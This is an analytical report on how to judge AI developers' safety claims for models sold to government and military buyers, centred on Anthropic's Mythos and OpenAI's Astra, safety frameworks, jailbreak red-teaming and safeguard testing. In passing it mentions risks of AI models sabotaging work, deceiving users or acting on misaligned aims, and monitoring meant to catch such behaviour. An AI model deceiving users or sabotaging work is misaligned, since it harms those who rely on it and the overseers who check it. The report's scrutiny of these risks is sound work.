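# Judging AI developers' safety claims about models sold to governments and militaries

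## Safety judgements and the governments that buy the models

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, judge the safety of their own products. Before a release, the developer decides how dangerous the model is, whether its protections will hold, and which customers may use it for which purposes. Those customers now include civilian government agencies, intelligence services and armed forces, which buy from the same few developers as banks and software firms. Much of the published evidence about the models comes from the developers that sell them.

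This can get awkward, as a case from April 2026 shows. On 7 April Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it would keep its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale, largely because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, only a limited set of partners would get it, and they could use it only for cybersecurity work. Government agencies then asked whether they could have it too. A week later Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed technology chiefs at the Departments of Defense, the Treasury, Homeland Security and State, among others. According to Bloomberg's report in the Miami Herald, *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, he wrote that the White House budget office was setting up protections under which agencies could begin using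 Mythos, but he promised neither access nor a date. An official soon insisted, in Nextgov's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026), that the office was not giving agencies any access. Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) reported that agencies were still asking for the model, and for guidance on using it, in June.

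Two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, was already using the model in April. Their claim became more believable in June, when *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the agency had lost access to a later version. Yet the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, was at the same time calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

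Some in the administration distrusted the warning. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one official accused the company of "fear tactics" that were winning it friends in government. The accusation is hard to prove or dismiss because the same statement works as both a warning and a sales pitch. A model that can break into a power company's network can also find the network's weaknesses before an attacker does, so an agency that believes the warning has a good reason to want the product. The agency needs to know how the company arrived at the claim, because it will get a weaker tool than it expected if the claim is inflated, and will bring a hazardous tool inside its own networks if the claim is true.

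### How a developer reaches its judgement

Safety testing starts while the model is still in training. Developers save versions of the model at different points, called checkpoints, which may differ in ability. They also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Tests of that version show what the model can do, whereas tests of the finished product show what a customer could get out of it, so a result means little unless the reader knows which version was tested. With Mythos Preview, early signs worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use an early version widely. That was on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of the model.

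Next, the developer tests the model's capabilities on tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, such as finding exploitable flaws in a web browser or helping someone plan a procedure in virology. It compares the results with the capability thresholds in its safety framework, the published policy that ties measured abilities to required protections. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. One of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covers a model that could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. A higher one covers a model that could do the work of the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that its newest model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one,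 and acknowledged some uncertainty. That same month, OpenAI judged that its GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

No test measures whether a model can replace a rare expert, so staff must judge from partial results. They also decide how to treat a result that looks bad. In Anthropic's September tests, the version without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have hit its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Those reasons are respectable, but Anthropic was deciding how much weight to give a score for a model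 it wanted to release.

Alongside these tests, staff or hired testers red-team the model by attacking it, mainly to find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past the safeguards. OpenAI used internal, external and automated attackers on Astra, and retried jailbreaks that had worked in earlier rounds. Attackers usually face several safeguards at once. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more when an account looks high-risk. Separate programs called classifiers screen exchanges and block the risky ones. Monitoring is used to detect bad behaviour by the user or the model.

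Anthropic concedes that its classifiers block some harmless work and that it deliberately chose a wide margin. It also sells a version with fewer restrictions, Mythos 5.1, to vetted customers. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, and only the safeguards differ. A government that has read about "the model" may therefore receive a product with different safeguards from the one it read about.

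After testing a model, the developer decides whether to release it and publishes the tests in a system card. The developer can also restrict the release. Mythos Preview was open only to approved customers. OpenAI released Astra widely but planned to give a group of testers first access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Restrictions can be short. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026, about two months after holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards.

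A developer's safety framework does not always determine whether it releases a model. In a footnote to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic explained that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. The company withheld it because of a separate judgement about hacking. An outsider relying only on the policy could not have predicted that decision, and could not count on the same restraint next time.

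Governments can overrule a developer, though in the main case so far the government acted after the models were released. In June 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the order unwarranted but complied by disabling both models for all customers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

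This process produces different kinds of claims. "This model can write working attacks on browsers" is a capability claim, and "Our classifiers stop the public from using it that way" is a safeguard claim. A fitness claim is about whether a model is reliable enough for a particular use, and system cards are less useful to a military buyer for judging this. Anthropic's September card covers seven areas, from catastrophic risk to the model's own welfare, but none is intelligence or military work.

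### Who buys, and how the model reaches them

Civilian agencies mostly want what companies want, plus help with the systems they protect. The Department of Energy worries about the electric grid and the Treasury about banks, and both could use a model like Mythos to find weaknesses in those systems. An unnamed administration official told Axios that every US intelligence agency used Anthropic's models. That is a broad claim from an anonymous source, though the NSA reports are consistent with it. More is publicly known about the armed forces than about the other government customers, and their uses are the least like anything in a system card.

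The simplest way to deliver a model is through a cloud service. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company offered Mythos Preview to its partners through its own interface and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. A cloud customer sends text and gets text back, while the weights stay with the developer and its cloud partners.

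A contractor often stands between the developer and the government. Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies the Maven Smart System, a military data platform with language models built into it. Maven's users work with Palantir's software, and the model underneath can change, as it did in 2026 when the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models with those of competitors. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's technology, said in September that about 90% of classified work had already moved, and that all of Maven had moved months earlier. Michael added that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better. However, he was a party to the dispute with Anthropic, and he offered an impression rather than the test results a buyer would want.

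The department runs a portal for everyday work, GenAI.mil, which it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and intends for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined at the end of August. All three have clearance at "Impact Level 5", the highest authorisation for handling sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The clearance concerns the security of the environment that holds the data rather than the model itself, which can still give wrong answers. Classified networks are separate, and outsiders can see very little of what a model does on them.

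### How the developers came to sell to the military

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows" for warfighting, intelligence and office administration. In these workflows, a model carries out a series of tasks with little step-by-step direction.

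The department could spend up to the ceiling but had not committed to spending that much. Accounts of the contracts' legal form differ. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* describes contracts under which the department pays for what it orders over a fixed period, while The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* describes two-year prototype agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules. The Decoder is probably right, since journalists later sued for the paperwork and it is for prototypes. That paperwork is the basis of The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

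Two of the four companies had earlier rules that would have barred them from some or all of this work. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until 2024. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge to keep its AI out of surveillance and out of technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Narrower limits have replaced the old ones. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits may well hold, but a company's statement about acceptable uses describes its policy on the day it was written, and both companies have shown that they can change their policies when they take on new kinds of customers.

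Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer after it insisted, in early 2026, on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". It refused the terms and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain government work. A federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August. A second case, under a different law, was still before the appeals court in Washington in mid-September.

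Other governments have similar arrangements. France's armed forces ministry has an agreement with Mistral AI, a developer in Paris. Axios reported that the NSA's counterparts in Britain have said they have access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also tests frontier models for the British government, so the same institute examines a model and helps provide access to it.

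### Who can check, and in what order

AISI and its American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government institutes that test models and can draw on classified expertise. Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which tested Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research, work outside both the developer and the government but depend on the developer for access. The customer can also run its own tests, and only it knows exactly what it wants the model for.

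It is unclear whether the customer does so. After the 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO how it had vetted the four models. An official said the department would assess risks during prototyping and declined to say more. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wanted a plain commitment to testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their weights, which would let the government examine far more than it can through a cloud service. Anthropic said it does not share them. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that military systems have always required an independent assessment of the maker's claims, and that the awards had come too quickly for one.

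The department is fair to argue that a prototype can hardly be tested for a use nobody has designed yet. That argument weakens as the models move into daily work on classified networks, which they had reached by 2026. The uses were known by then, so the assessment the official had promised should have been done.

Anyone outside the company and the department has to rely on what the two disclose, and the order in which they examine it matters. The first step is to check the exact wording of the claim, because "safe to release" and "safe to use for targeting" need different evidence. The second is to ask what the developer gains or loses if people believe it. Next come the evidence for the danger and for the safeguards, and then a comparison of the model the developer tested with the one the government received. A claim that a model is unfit for some military use needs separate care, because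 the seller is arguing against part of its own sale. The next step is to consider the outside testers, official and private, and how independent each one is. The developer's earlier judgements can then be compared with what happened later. The last step is to find out who is liable, under the contract or the law, if the claim is false.

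## Establishing what the developer has claimed

A developer that calls a model safe may be making a claim about its capabilities, its safeguards or its fitness for a particular use. The word "dangerous" is just as ambiguous. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a buyer who doesn't distinguish them can easily mistake proof of one for proof of another.

A capability claim describes what a model can do without safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote, "Our determination is that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross this threshold," referring to the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. A single good demonstration of Opus 4.6 doing that job from start to finish would refute the claim. A claim that a model can do something dangerous is much harder to refute, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly or gave up too early. Refuting it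 takes repeated failures by skilled people using the version without safeguards.

A safeguard claim is about whether a model's protections work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one, on the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons: "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column". Those criteria include protections that are hard to jailbreak "reliably, sustainably". A jailbreak that worked most of the time, for weeks, on the product customers use would therefore refute the claim, but a single jailbreak that Anthropic fixed within days would not. Anthropic adds that it cannot guarantee anything against attackers who keep adapting, which is honest but leaves the reader to decide how many jailbreaks are too many.

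A fitness claim is about a particular job. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that frontier AI systems were "not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. To refute him, the armed forces would have to set an acceptable error rate before testing a model, then show in realistic trials that the model stayed below it. Only the customer can sensibly set that rate, because it knows the consequences of an error.

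Evidence that a model is dangerous is poor evidence that it is fit for use. Suppose a model writes a working attack once in twenty attempts. It is dangerous because an attacker can leave it running all night and needs only one success, but it would be close to useless to a defender who has to act on each answer. Some sellers leave the buyer to judge fitness. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral pointed out that its customers can download its models' weights, decide how to deploy them and build in whatever controls they need. A ministry that buys on those terms has to make its own claim that the model is fit for use.

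### How a test result becomes a decision

Most capability claims refer to a safety framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed. Anthropic's framework is now at version 3.4, dated July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

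The three companies track different dangers. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could commit sabotage where people rely on them heavily, and one for the automation of research. It has none for hacking, which is why Mythos Preview could alarm the company without triggering any requirement in its policy. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind also has levels for cyberattack. A claim that a model is "below our thresholds" therefore covers hacking if it comes from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but not from Anthropic.

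OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. A reader who finds an OpenAI risk rating therefore has to check which document it belongs to.

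The thresholds are mostly descriptions in words. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, for instance, concerns whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists and make a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19. OpenAI has two levels in each category. At "High" a model could widen existing routes to severe harm, and at "Critical" it could open new ones. Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections. It had reserved these levels for the threats it thought needed the strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

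Anthropic's research threshold is unusual in being partly numerical. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to cause further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year rather than an 18-fold gain. In July the company clarified that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A developer whose models did much of its research could therefore truthfully report that it had not met the acceleration part of the threshold.

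Since October 2024, Anthropic has had its staff argue that a model is far enough below each capability threshold, rather than relying on a fixed test, because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or raise the alarm too soon. This is reasonable given how quickly the tests go out of date, but it means an outsider cannot say in advance what score would prove the company wrong.

Each company makes the final decision internally. At Anthropic, which publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only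 when the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway. The same Responsible Scaling Officer also decides what the policy means and checks major contracts against it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a written safety case before a model is broadly deployed, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the April update but found its governance section thin and its outside accountability limited. Much the same criticism applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, though Anthropic has gone somewhat further on paper, since the Trust can demand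 an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

Crossing a risk threshold often obliges a company to do less than it first appears. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that the safeguards work, which makes the framework a weak commitment. This is a good objection because OpenAI wants to release the model and also decides what "sufficiently" means.

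Anthropic lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and an official could easily mistake a recommendation for a promise. For the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protections that even well-funded attackers could not reliably beat, probably with security near the fourth level on the research institute RAND's scale. For its own part, Anthropic promises to extend its present protections to more kinds of use and to share policy advice on the most likely threats.

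Other military suppliers' safety policies vary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated comparison, lists eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development. The list includes Meta but not xAI, whose Grok is on the Pentagon's portal, though METR says xAI's policy includes provisions on accountability.

### "Crosses" and "cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. By September it had judged that Astra had reached that level. The August statement meant only that OpenAI's evidence did not show that Astra fell short of it. A developer can be in that position because its model is dangerous, because its tests are too easy to show whether it is, or because nobody has had time to run better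 ones. At the time of the August announcement, OpenAI's results were only a few days old, and it had reached its conclusion the night before.

To refute "Astra reaches Critical", a sceptic would have to show that Astra fails at the tasks in the definition even with good tools and patient testers. Refuting "we cannot rule it out" would mean showing that the evidence OpenAI already had was enough to rule it out, which hardly anyone outside the company could do. Still, "cannot rule out" is often the right conclusion to publish, because tests are short compared with the effort a determined attacker would make, and a developer that waited for proof might add its safeguards too late.

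Someone who reads only a negative finding can miss that the developer had the same doubt about it. In the notice clearing Opus 4.6, Anthropic admitted that ruling out the research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, to avoid relying on those judgements alone.

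If an agency wants a model for its hacking skill, a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" that skill does not guarantee that the model has it. The agency should still assume the model has the skill when deciding how tightly to confine it on its own network.

### Which models and customers the documents cover

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model the company has "publicly deployed". They also cover a model used only inside Anthropic if it could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those already reported. A model built solely for a classified government network would fit neither description as written, though Anthropic can choose to include additional models. The policy does not define "publicly deployed", so it is unclear whether restricted releases count. Anthropic did publish a full system card for Mythos Preview when only selected partners could use it.

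The other two frameworks also cover some internal use. OpenAI's addresses the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, causes harm inside the company. Google DeepMind's requires reviews of large internal deployments once a model reaches the framework's advanced levels for automating AI research. Neither provision helps much with a government's private version of a model, which is used outside the company but out of public view.

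The public record may have gaps even for a model within scope. Anthropic can redact parts of a Risk Report to comply with national-security restrictions or contracts with third parties. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. An outside review is required only if the model has crossed the research threshold and the redactions hide information important for judging the risk. A report on a less capable model could therefore omit most of what concerns a government customer without triggering a review, unless the Trust asked for one. At least 200 employees would see the full text, which is some protection, but that does not give the buyer's own staff access to it.

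Usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, have their own exceptions. Since 2024, Anthropic's has allowed contracts with government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", provided Anthropic first judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. An agency's actual limits are then in its contract, which the public usually cannot read. The general rules have also loosened, and not only at OpenAI and Google. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a group that campaigns on AI risk, notes that Anthropic and Meta had also banned military applications and then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

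### How a commitment can change

A developer can also rewrite the framework behind a claim. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separated the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry and dropped that unilateral commitment.

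Anthropic's reason was a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others kept developing with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay models past the research-automation threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make that argument and it cannot yet match them. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one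 is careless. Amodei has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

GovAI thought that, on balance, being honest about these constraints was better than keeping promises that Anthropic would not follow in practice. The benefit of the change would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how its rivals responded. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen them again.

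Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, and its critics may also be right that it should have seen this before making the promise. The second point matters more to a government customer, because the old promise had looked unconditional and lasted less than two and a half years.

The dispute resumed in November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. On the 18th the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, and of using its safety reputation to court investors, staff and the public. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also cited the February change and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The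 signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges, but Anthropic hardly did so "quietly", as the signatories put it, since Anthropic (2026) announced the new version in a public post and explained its reasoning. Some signatories also have their own AI companies. More importantly, "not a safe AI company" is a judgment about a company's conduct. Even if correct, it doesn't show whether a given Claude model can help make a weapon or whether its classifiers work.

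Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Amodei's announcement came in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed laws that would slow every company. That fits the February reasoning that Anthropic will accept limits that also bind its rivals. The delay is evidence that the company will sometimes give up time for safety, but it was voluntary, and no customer could have insisted on it.

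In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

Small edits to a policy can matter as much as a rewrite. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic's security standard first applied to one of its models, the company narrowed it to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from jailbreaks that many people could use, and much less from theft by a few employees. That may be right, but the change also made it easier for the company to claim that it met its standard. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know its date and find the version of the policy in force at the time. Laws in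 some places now attach consequences to these documents, though the companies still write most of the content.

### One announcement taken apart

OpenAI's August announcement about Astra opens with several claims in a few lines. None of the claims in the table is about whether Astra's safeguards would hold or whether the model is fit for an agency's work, so a buyer would need a separate statement on each.

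| What OpenAI wrote | Kind of claim | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests "indicate significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" | Capability claim about Astra | Earlier models do as well on the same tests, or outside testers cannot reproduce the results |
| OpenAI "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | Claim about the evidence on Astra's capability | OpenAI's own results had already shown that Astra fell short of Critical |
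| More capable models can strengthen defence and also speed up attacks | Capability claim about AI models in general | Very little, because it is compatible with almost any test result |
| OpenAI is sharing the news because transparency is important | Claim about the company's motive | Records of the decision that show a different reason; no test of Astra could settle it |

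## Asking what the developer gains or loses by the claim

Testing the models could not settle whether OpenAI disclosed Astra's abilities for the sake of transparency, or why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. A buyer can still ask what a developer stands to gain or lose if people believe its claim. The answer won't show whether the claim is true, but it affects how much the claim alone should persuade anyone.

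### Advertising, or a warning that costs sales

Many critics treated Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that a model was too dangerous to release to the public as advertising. Calling a car or a medicine dangerous hurts sales, but a security agency may want a tool that can break into computers, and a model too dangerous for the public is presumably good at that. Keeping the model off the market also makes it scarce and stops outsiders from finding out if it is less impressive than announced.

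Heidy Khlaaf, who had objected to the Pentagon's 2025 awards, noted in comments posted by the AI Now Institute that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or said how often the model reported flaws that were not there. She argued that withholding the model served the company's "safety first" image while making it harder for independent experts to check the claims. According to CCStartup, she called the announcement a "marketing post" on X and asked how much human review the findings had needed.

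In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport argued that Mythos was a modest step beyond Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already credited with finding more than 500 unknown flaws. He wanted readers to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone else had verified them. His later post *Dear AI Companies* called this style of publicity "doom trolling".

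Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. In Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million, but only to customers they pick. He granted that some of the safety concerns were real. OpenAI sells a competing product, and within days of Anthropic's announcement it said it would keep GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public too.

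Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a different accusation, dismissing the affair as "BS from self-delusion" in a post quoted by NewsX. Unlike advertisers who knowingly exaggerate, people who have deluded themselves believe what they say. If LeCun is right, a buyer could establish that Anthropic was sincere and still have no good reason to believe its claims.

Anthropic said that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have models with the same skills, and that restricting Mythos would give the makers of important software time to find and fix flaws in it first. In its announcement, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to this work and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It also passed up general sales of its most capable model. Rob Wiblin's *How scary is Claude Mythos?* took the warning as genuine and treated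 the lost sales as a real sacrifice, since the company's annualised revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months.

Others found the warning credible but did not accept all of it. Henry Ajder, quoted alongside Khlaaf, did not see "security theatre" and thought the claims substantial. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness", but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Schneier was harsher in a recorded interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, where he said that many smaller models were just as capable. These views can be reconciled, because a company can oversell a product and still handle it responsibly.

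Another argument for sincerity is that most industries have not tried to sell their products by frightening people. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* observes that even the nuclear energy industry always played down its risks. AlgorithmWatch, a critic of the AI companies, concludes that they have found a new way to distract from the harm they already do. Emily Bender makes a similar charge in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). But the same history could equally suggest that executives in other industries thought fear would be bad for business, and LeCun's dismissiveness while at Meta suggests that not every AI developer saw fear as a selling point.

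The comparison with nuclear power works less well for a model that can hack, because some customers would buy Mythos for the same ability that makes it dangerous, whereas nobody buys electricity because the reactor might melt down. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to exaggerate dangerous abilities that customers want. They have much less incentive to exaggerate a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, or its tendency to deceive its users, since few legitimate customers want either. Anthropic had less to gain from judging that its newest model had reached the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons than from praising Mythos's hacking, although an admission of either kind may help its reputation for candour.

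If the April announcement was advertising, we would expect evidence that outsiders could not easily check, a short restriction followed by a launch, rich or influential first users, and similar announcements from rivals. If it was a costly warning, we would expect Anthropic to have given up sales it could have made, let people with the skill to contradict it try the model, and kept the restriction until it had better safeguards. Governments would want the model in either case, so their interest, the most widely reported part of the story, is the least useful evidence for deciding between the two explanations.

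### Who wanted Mythos Preview

The basic facts about access come from Anthropic. It named eleven outside partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and said that more than 40 other organisations had access. That makes more than 50 in all, close to Schneier and Lie's figure, though Axios put the total at around 40. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 new organisations, according to the timeline on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

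According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the company said it had also briefed senior US officials before the launch, including some at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. A developer that expected its model to threaten those networks ought to have briefed these officials, but a developer looking for customers would have done so too.

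On Friday 17 April, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", The American Bazaar reported, though President Trump told reporters he had "no idea" about it. Nobody at the White House had publicly promised to buy anything, and an official told Fortune (2026) that the government would need to technically evaluate any new technology before using it.

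Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the most telling assessment of Anthropic's Mythos on record, because he had no wish to help the company and his department was fighting it in court. On 1 May he said that Anthropic remained blacklisted but called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment,’ Strikes AI Deals*. MeriTalk reported that he told a Politico conference the government would use Mythos to find and patch its own vulnerabilities, and would do the same with OpenAI's models. His view is hard to dismiss as salesmanship, but he didn't cite any test results, and he expected Google, xAI and others to produce similar models soon.

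At the same conference, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that the government should be "cultivating, not damaging" its relationship with Anthropic. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had been trying to drive the company out of its supply chain. Whatever Anthropic intended, it stood to gain from the warning, which had given an influential member of Congress a reason to take its side.

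Reports that agencies were using the model rested on weaker evidence. Two unnamed sources said the NSA was using it in April, but only one said its use had spread more widely within the Department of Defense. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Another unnamed person told Defense One (2026) that intelligence agencies wanted secure code and help finding weaknesses in networks. On 28 April, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported, without giving a source, that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had access but CISA did not. A day later, Axios described agencies as "clamoring" for the model but did not name any that had said so.

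The NSA's use of Mythos later became hard to doubt. In June the Financial Times reported, again from anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026). On 11 June Senator Mark Warner said in a public hearing that the NSA's director had told him how Mythos performed against classified systems (The Next Web, 2026). Warner's account was on the record but secondhand. None of these sources establishes whether the agency used the model in attacks on foreign networks.

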